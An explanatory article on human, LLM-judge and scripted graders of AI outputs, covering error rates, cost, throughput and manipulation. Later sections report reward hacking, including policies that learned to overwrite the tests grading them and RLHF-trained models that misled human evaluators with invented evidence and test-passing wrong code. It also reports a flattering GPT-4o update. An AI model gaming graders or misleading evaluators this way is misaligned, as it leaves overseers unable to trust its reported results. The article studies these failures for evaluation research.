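# Human, model and scripted graders of AI outputs: cost, accuracy and resistance to manipulation

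## What kinds of grader are there, and what are they asked to do?

A grader is anything that assigns a verdict or score to an AI system's output. The output may be an answer to a question, an essay, a computer program, or the end state of a long task such as booking a flight. Developers use graders to compare systems, pick the best of several attempts, supply the rewards that a model learns from in training, and decide whether an output is used at all. People once did most of this work, alongside simple programs that looked for a known answer. Since 2023, developers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, for much of it.

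Every common kind of grader can assess a bug fix, so it makes a good running example. Suppose a coding agent, an LLM that can read and edit files and run commands, receives a bug report and proposes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A scripted check is a program that grades by fixed rules. In this case it is a test suite, which runs the patched program and passes the patch if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others break. A human reviewer reads the changes and accepts them or sends them back, and may notice things that no test covers. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. It receives the bug report, the patch and usually a rubric (a written list of requirements), and returns a verdict with reasons. A panel gives the same material to several LLM judges and takes the majority verdict or the average score. Some ensembles also combine different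 grading methods. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes SWE-Judge, which combines a direct assessment of the patch, a check of semantic equivalence and newly generated tests.

Tests and human reviewers often disagree about the same patch. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 115 patches that an agent had written for 48 bugs in Google's code. Every patch made the failing test pass. Three engineers judged each patch against a rubric and discussed their disagreements. They called 44 valid and 71 invalid.

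Part of that gap comes from the test missing real faults, and part from the graders having different jobs. A test suite checks particular behaviors of the program, while a reviewer decides whether the code belongs in the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written.

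Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code-based, model-based and human graders, and counts panels among the model-based ones. It describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. Their main weakness is that they are brittle and fail valid outputs that don't match the pattern their author expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a check for 96.124991… rejected 96.12. It scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and with a less restrictive setup for the agent. Model-based graders are flexible and can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, they cost more than code, and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. Human graders provide the quality standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

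Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people sparingly, for validation. Developers can also combine graders, either by requiring every grader to pass the output or by setting a threshold for a weighted score. For coding agents, the usual combination is unit tests for correctness and an LLM judge with a rubric for code quality. This seems a sensible default for measuring a system. However, the guide's comparison of graders does not cover resistance to manipulation, which the guide addresses only in general advice to design tasks that an agent cannot pass by cheating.

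### Scoring modes

In pointwise scoring, the grader sees one output and gives it a mark, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a pass or fail. In pairwise scoring, it sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. In reference-based scoring, which can be combined with either of the other modes, it also sees a known correct answer, called the reference. For the bug fix, a pointwise grader would mark one patch, a pairwise grader would choose between two, and the natural reference would be the fix that the project's developers wrote.

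Choosing between pairwise comparison and absolute scoring can change the result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave outputs distracting features that LLM judges tend to like but that have no bearing on quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. A forced choice can also make a trivial difference look real. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to grade pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times in each mode. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept naming winners when they had to compare.

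References help most on factual questions, because the judge may not know the answer (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a reference can discourage a judge from rewarding length and irrelevant detail. References help less where many different outputs would be correct, because one correct output is a poor description of the others. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge the developers' fix in place of the rubric, its agreement with the engineers fell from 78% to 69%.

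### Ground truth, two error rates and kappa

Testing a grader requires a set of verdicts to treat as correct, called the ground truth. These verdicts usually come from experts, and they can be unreliable. The Google engineers agreed unanimously on only 81 of the 115 patches before they conferred. METR mixed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged into its reviewers' work, and the reviewers accepted 68% of them. So a grader that disagrees with the ground truth is sometimes right, and more often is grading a case that experts also find hard. Of the 22 bad patches that the Google judge passed, 14 had also divided the engineers.

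The counts for that judge, a Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a rubric that engineers had corrected, follow from the figures that Shi and colleagues report:

| | Engineers: valid | Engineers: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 | 63 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Total | 44 | 71 | 115 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, here 22 of 71, or 31%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, here 3 of 44, or 7%. Much of the literature calls these the false positive and false negative rates. The share of accepted patches that are bad is a separate measure, here 22 of 63, or 35%, and it also depends on how many bad patches were submitted. METR's "roughly half" is a figure of this kind. The test suite's error rates cannot be calculated from the Google sample, because the sample includes only patches that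 had passed the suite.

Scripted checks can reject correct work and accept incorrect work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details that the task never mentioned. Others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass.

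Raw agreement between the judge and the engineers is 90 of 115, or 78%. Two graders would agree fairly often even if they handed out their verdicts at random, and Cohen's kappa allows for that. The judge passed 54.8% of the patches and the engineers 38.3%. By chance alone, both would pass a patch 0.548 × 0.383 = 21.0% of the time and both would fail it 0.452 × 0.617 = 27.9% of the time, which makes 48.9% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available:

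κ = (0.783 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be close to 0 even when raw agreement is high. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to assess code that another model had reorganised. The judge agreed with human reviewers 77.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.047. The judge had called 94% of the changes successful and the humans 80%, so a grader that passed 94% of the changes at random would have agreed with the humans about 76% of the time. However, kappa drops when nearly all outputs fall in one class, even if the grader is decent. A report on a grader should give both error rates, which are harder to misread.

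### Random error and bias

Yagubyan measured random error and bias in the same two model judges. When a judge saw the same pair of answers repeatedly, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts went against its own majority. Taking the majority of repeated runs removes most of this random error, and on average 11 runs were enough to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. One of the judges also favoured whichever answer came first, on 72% of the questions. Rerunning the comparison in the same order would not remove this bias. The study is small and both models came from one provider, but the distinction between random error and bias does not depend on its figures.

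Averaging over more outputs reduces the effect of a grader's random errors but not its bias. The Google judge passed 55% of the patches, while the engineers passed 38%. With 115 patches, the standard error from sampling alone is about 4.6 points. With a hundred times as many, it would be about half a point, but the judge's pass rate would still be some 16 points too high. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, observes that adding tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

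*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula behind the gap. If θ is the true share of good outputs, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share that the judge passes is

θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*

which for the Google judge is 0.383 × 0.932 + 0.617 × 0.310 ≈ 0.548. The paper concludes that the judge's pass rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Strictly, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel, but that takes luck.

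Judge errors matter less when comparing two versions of a system, as long as the judge errs at the same rates on both. The formula then multiplies every true difference by 1 − *a* − *r*, here 0.62, so a real gain of 10 points would show up as about 6. If the rates differ, the scores can show a gain that isn't real. Suppose the new version is no better, but its bad patches look more convincing and the false acceptance rate rises from 31% to 41%. The judge's pass rate again rises by about 6 points, and the scores alone can't distinguish this from the real gain. Schultzberg shows that unequal accuracy of this kind can even reverse the sign of a measured effect.

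A panel averages out some of its members' random error, but not the biases they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the failure of its jury experiment to votes that were not independent. It also found that stronger judges were less biased, though one of the better models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

### Four levels of pressure

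How much a grader's errors matter depends on how the outputs were produced and selected. Pressure on the grader is lowest when the outputs were made without taking it into account. The Google patches put this low level of pressure on the LLM judge, but not on the test, which had already been used to screen them.

Selecting outputs by score puts some pressure on a grader, even when nobody intends to fool it. If an agent writes twenty patches and a developer keeps the one with the best score, that patch may be good, or the grader may have made an error in its favour. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that easy tasks yield a correct program within a few attempts, while on the remaining hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) discusses the finding that these false passes cap the accuracy of resampling. This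 is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people put pressure on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the mild form, in which the measure was always an imperfect proxy, from an extreme form, in which hard optimisation reaches unusual outputs where the link between measure and goal breaks down.

In reinforcement learning, a grader's scores are used to train a model, called the policy. The policy produces outputs, receives the scores as rewards, and shifts towards whatever scored well. If the grader wrongly gives some outputs high scores, the policy can learn to produce more of them. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high score without doing the work that the score was meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs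 than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. Errors with no pattern mostly slow learning down. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted patterned errors in an otherwise correct arithmetic checker, and depending on the pattern, training slowed, stalled early or collapsed. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to use in training. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed outputs but more vulnerable to reward hacking.

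The highest level is a person who sets out to fool the grader. An adaptive attacker knows the grader, or can probe it, and adjusts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks in which an attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of tasks with a single try and 28.5% with repeated tries. Models can also learn to attack the grader during training. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the case of a model that actively manipulates its grader, because models were then too weak to do it. The 2026 review includes experiments in which policies learned to overwrite the tests that graded them.

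The upper levels are so different because someone chooses which outputs the grader sees. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of ordinary patches. Of 1,000 such patches, half of them bad, it misjudges 50, and suppose 25 of those are bad patches that it passes. Someone measuring the agent draws from all 1,000 and gets a tolerable estimate. If an attacker who wants a bad patch accepted submits only patches from the 25, the grader is wrong every time. If the attacker finds one of the 25 on nine tries out of ten, the grader is wrong on 90% of the submissions. In general, if *E* is the set of outputs that the grader misjudges, its accuracy is 1 − P(*E*) on ordinary outputs and 1 − Q(*E*) on outputs that someone chooses to submit. Knowing that P(*E*) is 0.05 puts no limit on Q(*E*).

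A grader used to measure a system needs a small, or at least known, P(*E*), while one used to defend something needs a small Q(*E*). A defending grader is a gate whose verdict decides whether an output is accepted, so somebody may gain by fooling it. Q(*E*) depends on how much effort it takes to find a member of *E* and use it again, which a test on ordinary outputs does not measure.

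## What does a grade cost, and how fast does it come?

People usually replace human graders with automated ones to save money and time. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, measured both savings by giving the same outputs to people and to LLM judges. It used four benchmarks that experts had already scored: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 48 long answers about biology techniques (BioTAQ), 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier (TwistDNA). The judges were four OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

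The report compares five ways to set up a judge. In the single-rubric method, the judge gives a score based on one prompt containing the instructions, the scoring scale and the output. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. In the list-of-items method, the judge checks for each required element in a separate call, and the score is the sum of the yes-or-no answers. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an optimiser sets their weights. The fifth method uses DSPy, a software framework that searches for the prompt with the lowest error on a practice set. The practice sets for decomposition and DSPy were synthetic because expert labels are scarce.

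The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1, the judge that RAND later compared with people. Error is the average distance from the expert score, in percent, rescaled because the benchmarks use different scales.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | DNA agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | – | 8.6 |
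| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | 23.5 | – |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 46.9 | 18.8 |
| Nonexpert people | 15.9 | 18.7 | – | – |

The plain rubric was best or close to best on every benchmark, while the elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy overfitted to the synthetic examples and that metaprompting added noise. Some weaker models were exceptions. Asking about one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because small models struggle with many criteria at once. But each answer has between 1 and 22 items, so this method can take up to 22 calls per answer instead of one.

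The nonexpert figures in the last row come from a small pilot. Three administrative assistants each graded a different set of 47 essays, and three research assistants each graded all 48 biology answers. Their time cost $60 an hour. Each set of essays took one person about five hours and cost $300, or $6.38 an essay. GPT-4.1 graded a set in 10 seconds for $0.19, or 0.4 cents an essay. The biology answers took a person four hours and cost $240, or $5 each. GPT-4.1 graded them in 16 seconds for $0.16, or a third of a cent each. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 was about 1,500 times cheaper.

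RAND also priced the same hours at a typical rate for online crowd workers, $15.98 an hour including the platform's fee. At that rate, grading an essay would cost $1.70. RAND says the judge is still 726 times cheaper on essays, but its figures ($79.90 for crowd workers and $0.19 for the judge) give about 420.

The evidence that the cheap grader is also the better one is weaker than the table suggests. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the judge's lead was 3 points on essays and 1.5 points on biology, and the biology lead was not statistically significant. By the report's calculation, the pilot could reliably detect only differences above about 3.5 points on essays and 8 points on biology. The prices date from July 2025 and exclude the cost of the expert labels needed to test either kind of grader. The speeds aren't fully comparable, because the judge's calls ran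 in parallel and the human figure is for one person. A larger team would finish sooner at the same price per essay.

### From crowd workers to small models

Crowd work can cost less than RAND's estimate if the task is short and the cost of checking is excluded. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid $572 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for 1,200 usable labels. Each label recorded whether one text was factually consistent with another. That is 48 cents a label, or $1.43 an item with three workers on each. The $572 excludes the time of the researchers, who rejected 49% of the submissions and went through about five rounds of collection and review. Even the accepted labels agreed with one another barely more than chance would produce. GPT-4 labelled 640 items in about eight minutes for $4.50, or 0.7 cents each.

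Experts cost far more. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert labelling medical text charges $500 an hour and takes five minutes a label, or $41.67 a label. The hourly rate is the top of the range for oncologists, so many specialists would charge less. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the labour cost of one expert review of a research proposal at $54.90, against $0.0046 for an LLM to compare two proposals. If the LLM compares every pair, 30 proposals require 435 comparisons and 70 require 2,415. Even so, human reviews of 70 proposals would cost 346 times as much as the LLM comparisons, and the two costs would be equal only at around 20,000 proposals.

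Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the best price data for late 2026 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They ran three small, cheap LLM judges on 5,003 verdicts, each on a single criterion of a rubric. Per 1,000 verdicts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.37, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.84 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash $4.11. When the judges read the whole rubric at once, costs fell by almost half for Luna and Gemini.

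The same study includes a newer kind of grader, the decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. One called Jev cost 1.3 cents per 1,000 verdicts. It was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

A panel costs as much as its judges combined. All three small judges together cost $5.32 per 1,000 verdicts, less than the roughly $12.45 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

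Scripted checks have no comparable price list. Comparing a string with a known answer costs effectively nothing, and running a test suite costs only the machine time. If a server rents for 20 cents an hour and the tests take three minutes, a run costs one cent, which is more than many LLM verdicts cost.

| Grader | What it grades | Price per grade |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewer | One research proposal | $54.90 |
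| Medical expert, top rate | One medical text | $41.67 |
| Nonexpert at $60 an hour | One essay | $6.38 |
| Nonexpert at crowd rates | One essay | $1.70 |
| Crowd worker | One short consistency check | $0.48 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1, 2025) | One essay | $0.004 |
| LLM judge (small models, 2026) | One rubric criterion | $0.0004 to $0.004 |
| Panel of three small judges | One rubric criterion | $0.005 |
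| Decision model | One rubric criterion | $0.00001 |
| Scripted check | One three-minute test run (illustrative) | $0.01 |

The rows describe different tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For example, grading on a ten-criterion rubric takes ten single-criterion verdicts. With the most expensive small judge, that would cost about four cents, still far below any of the human prices.

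### Long and expert work

The savings are largest when a single grade takes an expert hours. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. In early trials, experts took tens of hours to grade each submission. Even at the $60 an hour that RAND paid its assistants, 20 hours would cost $1,200. The benchmark therefore uses an LLM judge, which separately checks each of the roughly 416 requirements in an average paper's rubric.

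PaperBench compared several models in that role, using replications graded by hand. It scored the judges by F1, which combines missed and false detections into one number. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

| Judge model | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

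The designers chose o3-mini as the judge because o1 cost over twelve times as much and scored one point higher on F1. The cheapest judge was not much better than guessing. Each submission took about 50 million input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) and 2 million output tokens. At the late-2026 list prices that Rao and Callison-Burch give, that many tokens would cost about $12 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $45 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $124 with the larger GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures are rough because newer models may use more or fewer tokens and providers often discount repeated input.

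HealthBench grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). If a physician needed one minute per criterion, grading a single AI system would take about 809 hours. HealthBench instead uses GPT-4.1, which agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same grader to Google's AI-written search summaries, with a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria. A full HealthBench run would now cost roughly $27 with Luna or $187 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, based on what Rao and Callison-Burch paid for a sample of its verdicts.

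Automated graders have replaced humans less completely for professional work. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared documents and other deliverables from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour. An experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader is faster and cheaper, but the paper's headline results still use the human comparisons.

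### Fixed and marginal cost

A price per grade leaves out what it costs to get a grader ready. The total is

total = *F* + *n* × *c*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of grades and *c* the marginal cost, the price of one more grade.

For scripted checks, *c* is tiny but *F* can be large. Someone has to write the tests, confirm that they pass correct work and fail incorrect work, and maintain a safe environment to run them in. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken suggests that developers often spend too little on confirming that their tests work. Running the code can also be expensive. PaperBench has to rerun each submission's code on a graphics processor, so its designers also offer a version that grades the code without running it. That version reduces the cost of judging to about $10, but its scores correlate only weakly with those of the full benchmark.

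An LLM judge needs a rubric and a set of labelled outputs to test the judge on. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the original paper. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, had two physicians grade each case and built a test set of 997 judgments. The physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the items that both had graded, so another group had to settle the rest. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, split 135 physicians into two groups and compared 82,500 decisions from each. Human time is the main expense even in smaller projects. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports about 75 hours of human annotation and $125 in API credits.

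Human graders need recruiting, instructions and often training. RAND's essay graders, for example, worked through eight practice items before they started. These costs are modest compared with the graders' hourly pay, which adds up for as long as the grading continues.

Suppose a company wants to grade a medical chatbot's answers. Experts cost $41.67 an answer, as in the *Metric Match* estimate, and finding and briefing them costs $1,000. A judge that checks ten criteria costs about $0.04 an answer. It also needs 200 expert labels ($8,333), the same $1,000 to find the experts, and another $1,000 of work on the prompt. The set-up sums and the number of labels are invented for the example. The two options cost the same when

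1,000 + 41.67*n* = 10,333 + 0.04*n*

which gives *n* ≈ 224. For 1,000 answers the experts would cost $42,667 and the judge $10,374.

Even a tenfold rise in the judge's price would only move the break-even point from 224 answers to 226. The number of labels matters much more, because each one costs as much as the expert grade that the judge will later replace. A judge therefore generally pays for itself after grading slightly more outputs than experts labelled to validate it. Choosing the labelled sample well saves money by reducing that number. Unell and colleagues pick a sample on which the judge's agreement with other models matches its agreement with them on the whole collection. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with 32.5% fewer labels on average. In their best medical case, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67.

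If the alternative is crowd work at $1.70 an answer, the same judge would need to grade about 5,600 answers to break even. This assumes that the crowd workers are reliable without testing them. If testing them requires the same 200 expert labels, both options include that cost, and the judge breaks even after about 600 answers.

When one team publishes its labels, *F* can fall close to zero for other teams. HealthBench released its physicians' grades, and *MeditronFO* (2026) used them to test whether Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model that teams can run on their own hardware, could replace GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's grades matched the physicians' slightly better than the physicians' grades matched each other (a macro-averaged F1 of 0.698 against 0.672). Gemma was also more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, so the project doesn't compare its scores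 with published ones. EvidenceAgentBench cites a case in which changing the judge moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models. Switching to a cheaper judge can therefore mean regrading old outputs as well as validating the new judge.

### Throughput

Reinforcement learning needs so many grades that speed matters as much as price. Each update to the policy has to wait until a whole batch of outputs has been graded. As an illustration, a modest run of 500 updates, each on 64 tasks with 16 attempts per task, needs 1,024 grades per update and 512,000 in all.

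At RAND's pace of five minutes per biology answer, human grading would take about 42,700 hours, or 21 working years, and would cost $2.56 million at $5 per grade. Even with a hundred graders, each batch would take 51 minutes, so the run would need about 18 days of round-the-clock grading, with the training hardware idle for most of it. Developers who want human judgment in training usually collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a model to predict them, and use that model to score the outputs.

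Grading every output in the run once would cost about $190 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $2,100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rao and Callison-Burch's 5,003 verdicts took Luna 859 seconds, Gemini 950 and DeepSeek 6,298, with 8 to 32 requests running at once. Jev took 29 seconds. At those rates, a batch of 1,024 would take Luna about three minutes, DeepSeek 21 minutes and Jev six seconds. More parallel requests would shorten these times, up to the provider's limits. A simple scripted check is faster still, but a test suite that takes three minutes per output needs many machines to match these times.

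Reasoning makes a judge slower and more expensive, because the judge writes out intermediate steps before its verdict and providers charge for those tokens as output. On the seven test sets with graded scales, Luna averaged about 90 reasoning tokens per verdict and Gemini about 680, which accounted for roughly $9.60 of Gemini's $16.70 bill. Setting the judges to high reasoning effort raised Luna's total cost by about a quarter and doubled Gemini's, and Gemini took 3.5 times as long. The extra effort did little to increase their accuracy advantage over Jev, which was significantly less accurate in 2 of 27 comparisons, down from 4 at the default setting. In the example run, high effort would bring Gemini's bill to about $4,400 and its time per batch from about three minutes to eleven. Grading a ten-criterion rubric one criterion at a time would multiply the cost by ten, and the time as well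 unless more requests ran in parallel.

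## How do human graders err, and can they be manipulated?

Developers pay for human grades largely because they treat them as the gold standard. Treating them this way makes sense only if graders mostly agree with one another and are mostly right when they agree.

Agreement varies a lot with the task and the graders. Experts judging professional work often agree on 70 to 76% of cases, as physicians did for JHealthBench-L and experts did for GDPval. Nahum and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples (kappa 0.49), while crowd workers agreed on 60.5% of 400 examples (kappa 0.07). The real gap between experts and crowd workers is probably larger, because the experts saw only examples on which LLMs had disputed the published label. On disputed examples, the crowd workers' kappa was −0.004, no better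 than chance.

Crowd workers do better when an error is easy to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark ten types of error in LLM outputs. They used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement, because it corrects for chance but is less sensitive than kappa to imbalanced classes. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check.

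Repeated runs of an LLM often agree with each other more than different people do. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found this for tweets and news articles, even when they compared ChatGPT with trained annotators. ChatGPT was also about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. However, consistency alone is weak evidence of quality, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

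Human graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the question has no single answer. Having them discuss their differences is one way to find out which. When Nahum's two experts did this, agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, so they settled about 39 of 54 disagreements. Most of those were probably mistakes or different readings of the guidelines, although one expert may sometimes have just given in. Discussion is less likely to settle differences in taste, and a majority vote only shows which taste was more common among the graders.

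### Wrong labels in published benchmarks

Nahum and colleagues also looked for mistakes in existing human labels. They took 160 examples from each of four public datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Four LLMs, each with four prompts, relabelled every example, and the researchers averaged their labels into one verdict. Where that verdict contradicted the published label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreement.

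Experts reviewed labels that LLMs disputed and found that 6.2% of the paraphrases, 8.1% of the fact-verification examples, 16.9% of the summaries and 21.2% of the dialogues were mislabeled. One dataset marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source text that named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. The LLMs were often wrong too, and the experts sided with the published label in slightly more than half of the disputes. But when the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors.

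Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73% and from second place to eighth, possibly because it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

The method favours LLMs, though, because the experts checked only examples where the LLMs disagreed with the original label. Any correction moved a label towards the LLMs' verdict, and mistakes that people and LLMs shared stayed in the data. The error rates are therefore minimums, and GPT-4 gained partly because it helped to choose which labels to check. GPT-4o did not take part in the relabelling and still gained nine points, so this selection probably does not explain all of the gains.

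### What sways a human grader

Attentive graders can still reward the wrong things. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different prompt, and crowd workers rated these below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their specific judgments. When other workers scored overall quality, refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

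Tone affects judgments of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound either cautious or authoritative, and themselves checked 300 examples for each error type. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. In cautious responses, the crowd workers reported more factual errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this doesn't show which causes which.

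The evidence on length is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of answers to programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this to a wordy, chatty style, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of tone and layout. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become excessively flattering. Fatigue is also a plausible cause of error, but Nahum and colleagues only list it as one and don't measure it.

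Some crowd workers use LLMs to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers used an LLM, based on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to an LLM, so the figure may not apply to grading. LLM use is also harder to detect in grading, because a worker who only picks an option leaves no text to analyse. A team that tests an LLM judge against crowd workers' labels may partly be comparing one LLM with another.

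### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

Human biases matter more in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the policy's scores come from a reward model that imitates human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a policy more convincing without making it more correct.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the model was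 rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 points. The false acceptance rate, measured on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, rose in all three settings:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
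| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setting, the readers' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

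Later work cast doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could not identify the right answer. The policy was given only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In those cases, it could learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

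Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward hacking did not return. So the original result depended on more than one detail of the setup.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that cutting long inputs is common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who lack time to check long texts. Some real graders do lack that time, but the original paper did not mention withholding the passage, and this choice makes the result much less informative about well-run training.

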